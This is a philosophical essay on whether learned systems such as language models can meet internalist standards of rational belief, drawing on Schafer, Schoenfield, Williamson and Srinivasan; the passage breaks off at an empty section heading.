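# Whether learned systems can meet internalist standards of rational belief

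## What internalists require, and what a learned system is

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. One of its long-running disputes concerns what makes a belief rational. Internalists hold that whether a belief is rational depends only on factors within the thinker's own perspective, such as her experiences, her memories and her other beliefs. Externalists hold that outside facts can matter too, for instance whether the process that led to the belief is a reliable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* puts the internalist claim in terms of duplicates: if two thinkers are alike in every internal respect, the same beliefs are justified for both. (Most of this literature speaks of "justified" belief. Internalists tend to use "justified" and "rational" for one status, whereas some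 externalists keep them apart.)

Philosophers developed these views with human thinkers in mind. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The main example is a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training gives such a system its methods of forming beliefs, if it has beliefs, and the system may be unable to find out what those methods are. Whether its beliefs could still be rational by internalist standards depends in part on which version of internalism one applies.

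### Access, mental states and planning

Access internalism, the most familiar version, requires that a thinker be able to become aware, by reflection, of what makes her belief rational. Suppose someone tells you that geese have landed in the park, and you believe it on her word. An earlier edition of the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak requirement, that you can call her testimony to mind, from a strong one, that you can recognise it as what supports your belief. Either requirement is too demanding if it covers everything that supports a belief. A driver who swerves to avoid a crash forms many justified beliefs in a second, from many sensory cues that she could never fully recover afterwards. It is more defensible to require that a thinker be able to become aware of some essential part of her grounds.

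Mentalism drops the requirement of awareness. A thinker needs only to be in the right mental states, and two thinkers in the same mental states have equally rational beliefs, whether or not they can reflect on those states. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, argue for this view by comparing pairs of cases. In one, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that the day is very warm because the newspaper forecast it. Bob then steps outside and feels the heat. His belief is now better justified than Ray's, and the obvious difference between them is mental. From this and similar cases they generalise that whatever improves a person's justification either brings an outside fact into the mind or is a change wholly within it. They offer this as support, not proof, and it leaves a gap because the example does not settle where the justification Bob already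 had in the lobby came from.

Mentalists can accept that mental states that reflection cannot reach make a belief rational, whereas access internalists cannot. Most of a person's beliefs are stored in memory, along with whatever supports them, and some mental states become accessible only through medical procedures. The disagreement matters a great deal for a system with rich internal states and poor knowledge of them.

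A third version ties rationality to planning. It holds that a standard of rational belief must be one that a thinker could use to decide how to form beliefs. Schoenfield (2015), in *Internalism without Luminosity*, represents a plan for forming beliefs, or "doxastic plan", as a set of conditionals of the form "in circumstances C, adopt belief state d". Schafer (2017), in *Epistemic Planning, Epistemic Internalism, and Luminosity*, draws a modest internalism from the idea of planning. It treats alike any situations that a thinker could not tell apart from the first-person point of view, but it does not require that the relevant factors be mental or that the thinker always be in a position to know about them.

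### The evil demon and the reliabilist alternative

Much of the attraction of internalism comes from a single thought experiment. In it, a counterpart of yours has had exactly your experiences, seems to remember everything you remember, and reasons as you do, but a demon deceives her so that her beliefs about the world around her are systematically false. She knows nothing of her surroundings, yet most epistemologists who have discussed the case judge that she is no less justified in her beliefs than you are in yours. She has reasoned as carefully as you have, and it is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning.

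The case is awkward for reliabilism, the main rival to internalism. In its simplest form, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to yield true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set out this view in a 1979 paper that some later epistemologists regarded as a paradigm shift, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* presents the objection that the deceived counterpart is no less justified than you are, even though the processes behind her beliefs are wholly unreliable, so a belief can be justified even if no reliable process produced it.

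Some reliabilists reject the intuition. They reply that the victim's beliefs are excused but not justified, just as people sometimes do what is impermissible without being to blame for it. Goldman tried judging processes by how they perform in "normal worlds", where people's general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception passes that test even when a demon interferes with it, but clairvoyance fails even in a world where it works. He later granted the victim "weak" justification because she is blameless, and kept "strong" justification for reliably formed beliefs. The internalist Laurence BonJour doubted that this answered the objection, since the intuition was that the victim is *at least as* justified as everyone else, and weak justification is a lesser grade.

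Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* describes taking perceptual experience at face value as both warranted and a reliable route to true belief. Internalists and externalists can accept both claims, but they disagree about whether the reliability helps explain the warrant.

For a reliabilist, learned systems pose no special difficulty in principle. If training has given a system processes that mostly produce true beliefs in the circumstances where people use it, its beliefs can be justified whether or not the system can tell that they are. Goldman's full definition also requires that the thinker have no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief if she had used it too. A system that could run a reliable check on its own answers, but doesn't, may therefore hold unjustified beliefs even by an externalist standard.

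### Having grounds and believing on them

A person can have good grounds for a belief without holding it, or can hold it for some other reason. Suppose Alice has evidence that house prices will rise but has never put it together, so she has no opinion on the matter. She still has justification for believing that they will rise, which philosophers call propositional justification. If she does come to believe it, the belief itself is justified (doxastic justification) only if it is based on the right grounds. If she ignored the evidence and believed it because of a dream, her belief would be badly founded even though she had good grounds for it.

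Most accounts of "resting on" involve some causal link between the grounds and the belief, and that link may well lie outside the thinker's perspective. Many internalists therefore confine their claim to propositional justification. This restriction matters for a learned system. Suppose a user gives a language model a document that strongly supports some conclusion, and the model states that conclusion. The document's support may not have produced the answer, because the model might have reached the same conclusion from the wording of the user's request alone.

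People also sometimes don't know what their beliefs rest on. In an example by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She is right, and she has picked up on subtle cues, but she cannot say what they were. Srinivasan thinks Nour knows that her host is racist and is therefore justified in believing it. Some people can sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it, and other philosophers conclude that these people have knowledge without rational belief. The same disagreement will arise over a system that cannot identify the sources of its beliefs.

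### How training produces dispositions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The computation depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. During pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows in some stretch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers usually go on to train the model further. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one widely used technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model that predicts how good an output is. The second model's scores then guide further changes to the first model's weights.

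Nobody writes down what the model should believe and when during training. Suppose a trained model gives more credit to a claim in technical language than to the same claim in plain words. That would be a belief-forming disposition, a standing tendency to adopt a particular belief, or degree of belief, in certain circumstances. It would exist because weights that happen to produce it did well in training, and no line of the program would specify it.

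Such a disposition can be hidden from outside observers. Engineers can print out every weight and still not see what rule, if any, the weights implement, and interpretability research exists largely to narrow that gap. A system can also be opaque to itself, meaning that it cannot accurately identify its own belief-forming dispositions. This is the kind of opacity that matters for internalism. Either kind can occur without the other. Researchers might establish a model's preference for technical language beyond reasonable doubt by testing it on thousands of paired questions, while the model's answers still deny the preference when it is asked. Or the model might describe the preference correctly even though nobody could trace it through the weights.

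Epistemologists do not count everything inside a person or machine as internal. The pH of a person's blood is external in their sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because it does not directly determine what her perspective is like or because she cannot discover it by reflection. The same goes for the fine structure of her nervous system and, by parity, for a model's weights. A mentalist could still count stored beliefs that the weights sustain, but the justification would come from the beliefs rather than the weights.

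People, like machines, could in principle be opaque to themselves. Silins, in *The Evil Demon Inside*, argues that a thinker could coherently be radically deceived about her own mind, and uses such scenarios to defend a form of internalism. A system that was consistently wrong about its own dispositions would be a milder version of that case.

### Whether a language model has beliefs to assess

All of this presupposes that a language model can be rational or irrational. Hofweber and colleagues use a representational sense of these words, in which a system is rational or irrational because of internal states that represent the world and explain its behaviour. They set aside a thinner sense, in which any system that does what it is supposed to do is rational. If a model's intelligent behaviour comes about in some way other than through such representations, norms of rationality do not apply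 to it, and it is *arational*, like a toaster, rather than *irrational*, like a person with contradictory beliefs.

Something can carry information without knowing or believing it. A reader can learn from a dictionary, or learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think it is too quick to argue that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. The same caution applies when researchers train a small classifier to read facts off a model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, it shows that the information is present, but not whether the model has a state that represents the fact and shapes what the model does.

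Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's states represent things and ask what more a belief requires. Their answer is that a belief must have truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake if she is not, but someone who only imagines it has not. For a model that has only been through pre-training, the standard is how well its states help to predict text. On this account, even an internal model of the world would not consist of beliefs, because a false but simple picture would meet that standard if it predicted the text better. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change the standard, and so might a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or training text that developers chose for its truth. States with truth as their standard can be beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them because beliefs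 that contradict each other cannot all be true.

Rewarding a model for truthfulness may not give it truth as a standard. Human raters reward what they take to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. In their conclusion, Hofweber and colleagues nonetheless treat models trained on human feedback as trained for truthfulness, which is more than their argument establishes. Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret, because they could be a failure of rationality or what a model ought to have learned from text full of contradictions.

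The paper also proposes a way of measuring a model's credence, its degree of belief between 0 and 1. One asks the model whether *p* is the case and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(*p*), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(*p*). The credence is then

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence in *p* is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues say that this measure captures only what a model reveals in its answers, and that it would fail for a model able to lie.

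Their most serious restriction here is on belief change. They hold that norms for updating on evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what evidence would be for a system without perception, and because editing or retraining a model alters its beliefs from outside. If this were true in every case, it would make little sense to ask how a model ought to form beliefs. But it fits changes to the weights better than it fits cases where a model with fixed weights reads a document, an image or a set of search results and answers accordingly. In those cases the input plays at least part of the role of evidence, so a conditional such as "in circumstances C, adopt belief state d" can apply.

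"Belief" here means a state that represents something as true, is defective if that thing is false, and helps explain what the system says and does. It need not be conscious or match what the system says. Whether any language model has such states is unsettled, and everything below about the rationality of language models applies only if some do.

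## From planning what to believe to internalism

Karl Schafer's argument for internalism starts from the purpose of judgments of rationality. He first gave it in 2014 and revised it after Schoenfield objected that its central principle was either implausibly strong or too weak to support internalism. The revised argument claims less and is clearer about what a thinker must be able to do for a plan for forming beliefs to be of any use to her.

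### A creature that regulates its own beliefs

Schafer imagines a designer building a creature somewhat like us, whose beliefs and desires combine to produce its choices. The designer can hardwire some of the creature's ways of forming beliefs, so that a given input always has the same effect. Others are better left flexible, so that the creature can adapt them to its experience, social surroundings and needs. A flexible creature needs some way to regulate itself, so the designer gives it doxastic plans, which are attitudes that do for belief what ordinary plans do for action.

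The creature also lives among others of its kind, and they depend on one another for information. They need a language for telling each other what they believe. It helps if they can also say how they plan to form beliefs, so that they can coordinate their methods. Schafer suggests that human talk of rational and irrational belief has much the same purpose. Someone who calls it irrational to trust horoscopes is helping to regulate how she and the people around her form beliefs.

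One could take this to mean that a judgment of rationality is at least partly a plan. Allan Gibbard holds a view of this kind, called expressivism, about normative judgments in general. Schafer's argument relies only on the weaker claim that regulating belief is the main function of such judgments and that the creature's plans are a good model of that function. Philosophers can then ask which features of the concept of rationality this function requires, and which are accidental additions that we might be better off without. For internalism, the question is whether a sensible planner would treat situations alike whenever they are the same from her point of view.

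An obvious objection is that belief is not voluntary. A person can decide to water the garden, but she cannot decide to believe that it is raining because someone has offered her money to believe it. Schafer agrees that a creature able to believe whatever it chose, with no regard for truth or evidence, would not have beliefs at all, but he concludes only that the capacity to plan must work within limits set by the nature of belief. People do seem to make plans within those limits, such as to believe whatever the experts tell them on some subject, or to keep trusting their eyes after someone has raised doubts about them. Schoenfield replies similarly that, whether or not belief is voluntary, people influence their beliefs by thinking about how to respond to a body of evidence and then settling on a method. A person might settle, for instance, on suspending judgment about what is wrong with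 her car if a friend who is an amateur mechanic disagrees with her. Kearl (2023) has since proposed a model in which conditional beliefs play part of this role, because they respond to reasons and they start and sustain a thinker's mental behaviour.

These replies make the idea of planning what to believe credible, but they don't establish how much of anyone's belief formation is governed by plans. In Schafer's own story, the creature does not regulate the hardwired part by planning.

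### Distinguishing the demon's world

Suppose someone plans to do A if condition C holds and not to do A otherwise, but is certain that whether she does A will not depend at all on whether C holds. Her plan is pointless, because such a plan is meant to make her action depend on C, or depend on it more than it otherwise would. Schafer draws from this a principle he calls Weak Distinguishability: it is rational to plan to do A in circumstance C1 and not to do A in circumstance C2 only if whoever carries out the plan can at least sometimes distinguish C1 from C2 when in one of them.

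Here, a person "distinguishes" C1 from C2 if what she does depends on which of them she is in. She need not know which it is, or even have a belief about it. C1 and C2 can be facts about the outside world.

An evil demon's victim has exactly the same experiences as someone in ordinary surroundings. One might plan to believe one's senses in ordinary surroundings but not in the demon's world, a plan Schafer calls "I Ain't 'Fraid of No Demons". Anyone who managed to conform to it would avoid many false beliefs. But Weak Distinguishability rules the plan out, because the demon supplies every cue that ordinary surroundings would, so nobody's beliefs could be sensitive to the difference. This holds even if, as many externalists think, a person who sees a tree in good light can know that no demon is deceiving her, because she would form all the same beliefs if one were.

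The principle therefore helps to explain why it seems wrong to fault the demon's victim for trusting her experience, since the alternative is a plan that nobody could use. It does not establish internalism in general. Schafer considers a plan he calls "Trust My Senses", which is to believe P when one sees that P, and not to believe P when one's senses are deceiving one about it. This is an externalist plan, because whether someone really sees that P depends on the world as well as on her experience. Yet it passes the test, because people can often tell when their senses are deceiving them. For example, a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, but people who have seen the effect before do not believe that the stick is bent.

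Schoenfield had already presented the general point as a dilemma. Suppose a planner must *always* be able to distinguish the circumstances that her plan treats differently. Then she may not plan to go to the shop if there is no milk in the fridge and to stay at home if there is, because a hologram of milk could fool her. Yet that is a perfectly good plan. She could instead plan to go to the shop if there *appears* to be no milk, but that helps only if she can always tell how things appear to her. Now suppose that she need only sometimes or usually be able to distinguish the circumstances. The milk plan is then acceptable, but so are externalist plans about belief, since people can usually tell whether there is milk in the fridge.

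### Plans that hold other things being equal

Schafer accepts that Weak Distinguishability is not enough by itself, and he looks for a further principle that would take him from the demon plan to Trust My Senses. He first considers Closure, the principle that if it is rational to plan to do A under condition C, then for any further condition D, it is also rational to plan to do A under C and D.

Combined with Closure, Weak Distinguishability leads to the strong requirement that Schoenfield found implausible. Trust My Senses covers every case in which one's senses are deceiving one, including a demon's world where every experience is just as it would be in ordinary surroundings. It also covers every case of seeing, including those ordinary surroundings. Adding these details to the two halves of the plan yields a plan to treat the demon's world differently from its ordinary twin, which Weak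 Distinguishability rules out. Given Closure, Trust My Senses cannot be rational either. (The derivation also assumes that if each of the two detailed plans is rational, the pair is too.) The same reasoning applies to any plan that treats two conditions differently if some case of one is indistinguishable from some case of the other.

There are good reasons to reject Closure. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house can rationally plan to help, given that she promised. It does not follow that she can rationally plan to help, given that she promised and the friend has since released her. The thought that motivated Weak Distinguishability doesn't support Closure either. A plan succeeds if it makes action more sensitive to some condition, even if it doesn't make action perfectly sensitive in every case.

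Schafer's second attempt appeals to how people understand their own plans. Diane plans to water the garden if it doesn't rain. Todd asks whether she plans to water it even if it hasn't rained but she believes that it has. She would naturally answer that she doesn't, and that she wasn't concerned with weird situations like that. Her plan therefore had a tacit proviso that other things be equal. It would be puzzling if she denied having any plan for Todd's case but still insisted that she plans to water the garden whenever it doesn't rain, no matter what else happens. Schafer concludes that Closure holds for plans without a tacit proviso. He calls this restricted principle CP Closure, after the Latin *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". The promise is no longer a counterexample, because the plan to help had a tacit proviso.

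From CP Closure and Weak Distinguishability he derives a constraint on doxastic plans in two parts, which he calls CP Planning Internalism:

- A plan may treat two situations differently without a proviso only if the thinker can always distinguish them. Otherwise it must cover only what she will do if things are normal in other respects.
- If the thinker can never distinguish two situations, her plans should not treat them differently at all, even with a proviso.

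The plan Trust My Senses remains acceptable if "other things being equal" is added and that proviso excludes the demon's world. A plan to believe P when one can thereby know that P is also acceptable, although its condition is about as externalist as possible. Schafer still counts the result as a mild internalism, because no acceptable plan commits a thinker, directly or indirectly, to believing one thing in ordinary surroundings and another in the matching demon world.

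This is less than most internalists want, since a plan whose proviso excludes the demon's world does not apply there and so cannot be used to judge the victim, favourably or unfavourably. Schafer considers the idea that everyday plans are imprecise versions of an ideal master plan with no provisos. A master plan would have to cover both situations and treat them alike, which would close the gap. But he allows that there may be no rational master plan, in which case the gap remains.

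CP Closure rests on intuitions about Diane that not everyone will share. One of Schafer's referees suggested that she might well answer yes. On the referee's view, she does plan to water the garden even if she wrongly believes that it has rained, and in that case she would fail to carry out her plan. Schafer finds it more natural to say that she would fail to form a correct belief about the weather. For many plans, the referee's description seems better. If a hospital plans to give a drug to every patient with a certain infection, and a nurse misreads a test so that an infected patient goes without, most people would say that the hospital failed to do what it planned. On that description, a plan can be rational and free of provisos even though part of it, taken alone, would be useless, so CP Closure is false.

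An externalist can accept Weak Distinguishability, reject Closure in both forms, and keep her externalist plans. She can also explain the intuitions that favour internalism. On her account, people rightly sense that it would be irrational to plan separately for the demon's world and its twin, but wrongly extend that judgment to externalist conditions in general. She would see the internalist concept of rationality as the product of what Schafer calls "conceptual drift" away from the concept's function. She would still need to explain why Closure is tempting if it is false. Schafer thinks both positions have some plausibility and leans towards the internalist one. But his case for Weak Distinguishability, which both sides can accept, is much stronger than his case for CP Closure.

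### Williamson's small steps

Schoenfield's dilemma depended partly on whether people can always tell how things appear to them. Many philosophers have assumed that they can. *Cognitive homelessness* describes a constant temptation to postulate a realm in which nothing is hidden from us. Descartes thought this realm was one's own mind. A condition is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are. Timothy Williamson argues, most fully in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), that only trivial conditions are luminous, and that being in pain and feeling cold are not.

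His argument concerns a person who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets it out in steps. All morning the person concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Divide the morning into milliseconds. If it lasts six hours there are 21.6 million of them, and she is aware of no change in her feelings from one to the next. Now make four assumptions:

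1. She feels cold at dawn.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold. (For someone concentrating this hard, this follows if feeling cold is luminous.)
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so by assumption 2 she knows it, and by assumption 3 she feels cold one millisecond after dawn. By assumption 2 she knows that too, so by assumption 3 she feels cold two milliseconds after dawn. After 21.6 million rounds, she feels cold at noon, which contradicts assumption 4. Assumptions 1 and 4 only describe the morning, so either 2 or 3 is false. Williamson keeps 3 and rejects luminosity.

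Williamson defends Assumption 3 on the ground that knowledge must be safe from error, so that nobody knows something if she could easily have believed it falsely. The assumption needs a defence because it may look suspiciously like the premise that one hair cannot make the difference between being bald and not being bald, which also leads to absurdity by small steps. To see how the defence works, suppose that the strength of a person's feeling of cold falls from 10 at dawn to 0 at noon, that she feels cold as long as it is at least 5, and that her judgments can easily be off by 0.1. At 5.05 she feels cold and believes that she does, but she could easily have had the same belief at 4.95, where it would have been false. Her belief at 5.05 is true but not safe enough to be knowledge, so she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

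The main objection is that safety alone does not imply assumption 3. Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* that a person might stop believing that she feels cold just when she stops feeling cold, which would leave no nearby false belief to threaten her knowledge. This could happen if the feeling and the belief about it are partly the same state, a possibility that, in Berker's view, Williamson simply assumes away. Srinivasan answers that a false belief threatens the person's knowledge if it could easily have occurred, even if it did not occur on the actual morning, and that human dispositions to believe are probably too coarse to match feelings exactly in every similar case. She also defends a second version of the argument, based on degrees of confidence, that is meant to work even if feeling and belief are linked as Berker suggests. Both versions rely on an empirical hypothesis about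 what people are like, so whether the argument applies to a learned system depends on how coarse that system's dispositions are.

The argument also applies to rationality in any sense, including an internalist one. As Berker explains, a gradual series can lead from a case where it is rational to believe something to a case where it is not. If Williamson is right, then somewhere in the series the belief is rational but the thinker is not in a position to know that it is rational.

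### Norms for thinkers who can be wrong about themselves

Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, uses this result against a common motivation for internalism. She calls a condition transparent if one is always in a position to know whether one is in it, and Anti-Cartesianism is the view that no conditions are transparent. Access internalists often complain that a thinker cannot always tell whether a reliable process produced her belief, and they propose a norm she can apply from the inside, such as believing only what is probable on her evidence. If Anti-Cartesianism is true, she cannot always tell what is probable on her evidence either, so the complaint counts against every norm.

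Internalists who want norms that a thinker can always apply usually defend them by appealing to guidance or blame. Srinivasan tests the appeal to guidance with the example of a Passover host, who ought to set one more place than there are guests. This norm plainly guides people, even though a guest may not turn up and the host will then have set the wrong number of places. If this everyday kind of guidance is enough, reliabilist norms provide it too, because people often know that a belief, such as a perceptual one, came from a reliable process. If guidance requires that one can always tell whether the norm's condition holds, no norm provides it. Either way, guidance as such gives no reason to prefer internalist norms.

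An argument about blame leads to a similar result. Internalists of this kind want norms that anyone who understands them is blameworthy for violating. In Srinivasan's example, Fred knows that he ought to give to the more effective of two charities. He researches both thoroughly, but misleading evidence favors the less effective one, so he gives to that one. He has violated the norm through bad luck and does not deserve blame. If people can also be blamelessly ignorant of their own mental states, they can violate internalist norms without deserving blame.

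An internalist could reply that internalist norms guide people *more often*, or match blame more closely. But that is partly an empirical claim, and Srinivasan cites Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that people often know their surroundings better than their own experience. Her criticism applies only to access internalism, since mentalists need not claim that mental states are transparent. She does ask why rationality should depend on mental states alone if they are not transparent, and is convinced by Schoenfield's answer, which does not rely on privileged access.

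In *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, Bradley (2026) grants Anti-Cartesianism and still defends the link between internal norms and guidance. Even if no single non-trivial internal norm can guide a thinker in every situation, there may be some internal norm that can guide her in each one. A person on the borderline of feeling cold cannot use a norm for people who feel cold, but she may be able to use a norm for people who do not feel hot. Bradley then joins all such conditionals into one "Uber-norm", with a clause for each total body of evidence a thinker might have access to. It is doubtful that this restores all that access internalists hoped for. A person can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it, so she might fall under one clause of the Uber-norm without being able to tell which. The norm would then guide her only if she could follow a clause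 without first identifying it.

Schafer's account of distinguishing allows that someone carrying out a plan may respond to a condition without knowing that it obtains. This gives him a first reason to think that his internalism survives Williamson's argument, which is about what people are in a position to know. The reason is unlikely to be enough, because behaviour, like belief, can fail to track small differences. If the person in Williamson's example plans to put on a sweater when she feels cold, she will probably sometimes feel cold near the borderline and not reach for it.

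Schafer puts more weight on a second reason. If there is no interesting condition that a thinker can always distinguish from its absence, his constraint still allows plans, as long as each has a proviso. He finds this sensible, since planning without a proviso would mean acting as if one had access to facts that one does not have. The requirement covers inner and outer conditions alike, so he does not need a special set of states that people know better than other states.

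The reply is consistent, but it makes the view very modest. If every rational plan has a proviso, there is no master plan, and without one the view cannot support the judgment that the demon's victim is rational. The view is left with only the rule against treating two situations differently when the thinker can never distinguish them. That rule follows from Weak Distinguishability, which the externalist also accepts. The two sides then disagree only about whether plans such as Trust My Senses have a tacit proviso.

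### What the constraint requires of a learned system

To distinguish two situations, in Schafer's sense, is to respond differently to them, so a learned system does not violate the constraint merely because it cannot report a difference. Suppose a plan requires a language model to give less credence to a product review if the seller wrote it. If the model's credences do drop for sellers' reviews, it distinguishes the two kinds of review, even if it denies when asked that authorship has any effect. Another model might explain very well why sellers' reviews deserve less trust, yet fail to distinguish them from other reviews because its credences are the same whoever wrote them.

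A language model that works from text alone, with its weights fixed, has no way to respond differently to an honest document and a forgery that matches it token for token, if nothing else in the input differs. The two documents are the model's equivalent of ordinary surroundings and the demon's world. A plan to believe the honest document and reject the forgery would be irrational for the same reason as the plan about demons, however accurate the model's self-knowledge.

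A system that is opaque to itself also exposes an ambiguity in the constraint. Schafer motivates the constraint with a planner who is *certain* that her action will not be sensitive to some condition, but he states it in terms of whether she *can* distinguish the circumstances. This makes no difference in the demon case, because everyone who considers it knows that the victim cannot distinguish them. An opaque system, however, may be wrong about which differences it responds to. If the constraint concerns actual sensitivity, as Schafer's wording suggests, these mistakes do not count against the system's plans. They may count heavily if the constraint concerns what a planner can reasonably expect of itself.

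Sensitivity produced by training may also not depend on a plan. It may be more like the responses that Schafer's designer hardwires, and there is reason to assess plans and dispositions separately. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues for this using conditionalization, the rule that on learning E one's new credence in H should be one's previous credence in H given E. She argues that conditionalization looks like a bad plan by the standards people naturally apply to plans, but that it is good to be disposed to conditionalize. If she is right, evidence that training has given a model a good disposition does not show that the matching plan would be rational to make. Schafer's constraint applies directly to the model only where something in it functions as a plan. A written instruction in its input might do so if it changed how the model went on to form beliefs.

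## When a plan is carried out differently from how it was made

Unlike Schafer, Schoenfield does not object to a plan merely because its conditions concern the outside world. She defends internalism by arguing that when people carry out a plan differently from how they made it, as they often do, what they do instead depends on their mental states.

Externalists challenge all internalists to explain why external conditions could not do equally well whatever job internalists assign to internal ones. Schoenfield counts a condition as internal only if it is a current mental state that the thinker could be in whether or not it matches the world, such as seeming to see a tree, as opposed to seeing one. Many internalists answer the challenge by saying that thinkers have a special way of knowing their own minds. Schoenfield replies that people also have a special way of recognising faces, and nobody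 concludes that epistemology needs norms about faces. She looks for an answer in what causes beliefs instead.

### Paul Revere's lanterns

Her main example comes from the American Revolution. Paul Revere and his friends need a way to tell others which way the British are coming. Revere proposes to light one lantern if they come by land and two if they come by sea, and everyone likes the plan. Then someone suggests that the British might use decoys to make it look as if they are coming by land when they are coming by sea, or the other way round, and the friends begin to have doubts. This puzzles John Hancock. He says the plan is to light one lantern if the British really are coming by land, not if they *appear* to be, so decoys are no reason to reconsider it.

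Hancock is right about what the plan prescribes, but he overlooks what will happen if Revere adopts it. Revere will find out about the British by looking, so he will light one lantern if they appear to be coming by land and two if they appear to be coming by sea. Schoenfield calls this the Revere* plan. If decoys would fool him four times in ten, his friends should expect the wrong signal four times in ten. That is a reason against making the original plan, even though anyone who managed to follow it would never send a wrong signal.

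Revere does not need to know how things appear to him. He looks and lights the lanterns without first forming a belief about his visual experience and consulting it. There is also nothing wrong with the original plan when decoys are unlikely.

Schoenfield generalises from the case with two premises, where an internalist plan is one whose conditions are all internal:

- **Endorsement.** Suppose you are planning in order to bring about something valuable, and you expect that if you make plan P you will conform to plan P′. Then you should not make P unless you expect relatively good results from conforming to P′.
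- **Implementation.** Whatever plan P you make, there is some internalist plan P′ that you should expect to conform to as a result.

Together they imply that every plan has an internalist counterpart, and that a plan is acceptable only if one expects good results from conforming to that counterpart. For plans about what to believe, good results are having true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

Endorsement is hard to deny for anyone who plans for the sake of results, since it would be strange to favour a plan while expecting bad results from what one does after making it. The argument therefore depends mostly on Implementation.

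### Why responses end in internal states

Schoenfield bases Implementation on a 2002 paper by Ralph Wedgwood about what it is to follow a rule. Suppose someone adopts the rule of adding salt to the water when it boils. She adds the salt because the water is boiling, but more fully, because she believes that it is boiling, and she believes this because she has an experience that represents it as boiling. Wedgwood argues that a full explanation in ordinary psychological terms will always end in an internal condition like this experience. If we replace the external condition in a plan with this internal one, we get the plan that the person will conform to.

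The internal condition predicts the response better because it is closer to the response in the chain of causes. Suppose Billy throws a ball, which may break a window and leave glass on the floor. We can predict whether there will be glass on the floor better from whether the window breaks than from whether Billy throws the ball. Likewise, we can predict what the cook will believe better from how the water looks to her than from whether it is boiling.

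None of this depends on privileged access, and neither Schoenfield nor Wedgwood appeals to it. *Internalism Re-explained* argues that access internalism leads to an infinite regress. Suppose that the reasons for a belief help to make it rational only if the thinker can know about them by reflection. Then whatever puts her in a position to know about them also matters to whether the belief is rational, so she must be able to know about that by reflection too, and so on. Wedgwood also holds that a rule can be worth recommending even if people can't follow it every time it applies. People can't always follow even the rule "from *p and q*, infer *p*", because some conjunctions are too complex to recognise and a reasoner may fall asleep before she finishes.

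Wedgwood draws a stronger conclusion than Schoenfield does. He holds that the rules of rationality are the ones a thinker can follow directly, without following some other rule. Schoenfield doubts this, and imagines Martians who assume that they can never be wrong about medium-sized objects in front of them. They ordinarily explain a belief about a tree by citing the tree itself, not how it looked. Their assumption is mistaken, because a demon could deceive them as easily as it could deceive us. An internalist should want to say that a deceived Martian is rational, even though the Martians leave appearances out of their explanations. We therefore cannot determine what rationality requires from where a society's explanations happen to end. Schoenfield uses such explanations only to predict what a planner will do.

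She accepts that this makes Implementation an empirical claim. If psychologists discovered that people who make plans do not end up conforming to internalist plans, internalist plans might lose their importance. To critics who want an argument free of empirical assumptions, she replies that nobody can plan without some expectations about their own mind. Someone who settles on a plan must think that doing so will probably lead to something like what the plan prescribes, or they have only a hope or a wish. Even a thinker who set out, like Descartes, to doubt as much as possible would need a few beliefs about their own psychology before planning what to believe.

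### How much internalism the argument supports

Schoenfield concludes that internalist plans limit which plans it makes sense to adopt, even for externalists. She does not claim to have shown that the rationality of a belief depends only on internal conditions. Suppose two people are about to enter a room. One plans to believe that the wall is red if it looks red and nothing seems amiss, and the other plans to believe it only if her belief would be knowledge. They will end up with the same beliefs, since the second person also has to go by how the wall looks. Before she goes in, the second person must therefore also think that the wall is probably red if it looks red. Despite her externalism, she still faces the old problem of whether appearances are a good guide to the world, and she will be fooled in the demon's world like everyone else.

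The argument may also have consequences for praise and blame. Sinan Dogramaci has proposed that people criticise each other's beliefs in order to change how others form them, so that they can rely on one another's testimony. Suppose we want people to adopt P, and someone who has adopted it tries her hardest to follow it but conforms to P′ instead. Criticising her would be pointless, because if she keeps P and tries just as hard, she will do the same thing next time. She could expect to do otherwise only by giving up P, which we don't want. So on Dogramaci's view, whether someone deserves blame for a belief depends only on internal conditions. This would clear the demon's victim of blame, a judgment that Schafer could not reach without a master plan. But Schoenfield doesn't commit herself to Dogramaci's proposal, and, as the debate about reliabilism showed, someone may be blameless without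 being rational.

### The pilot and the fuel calculation

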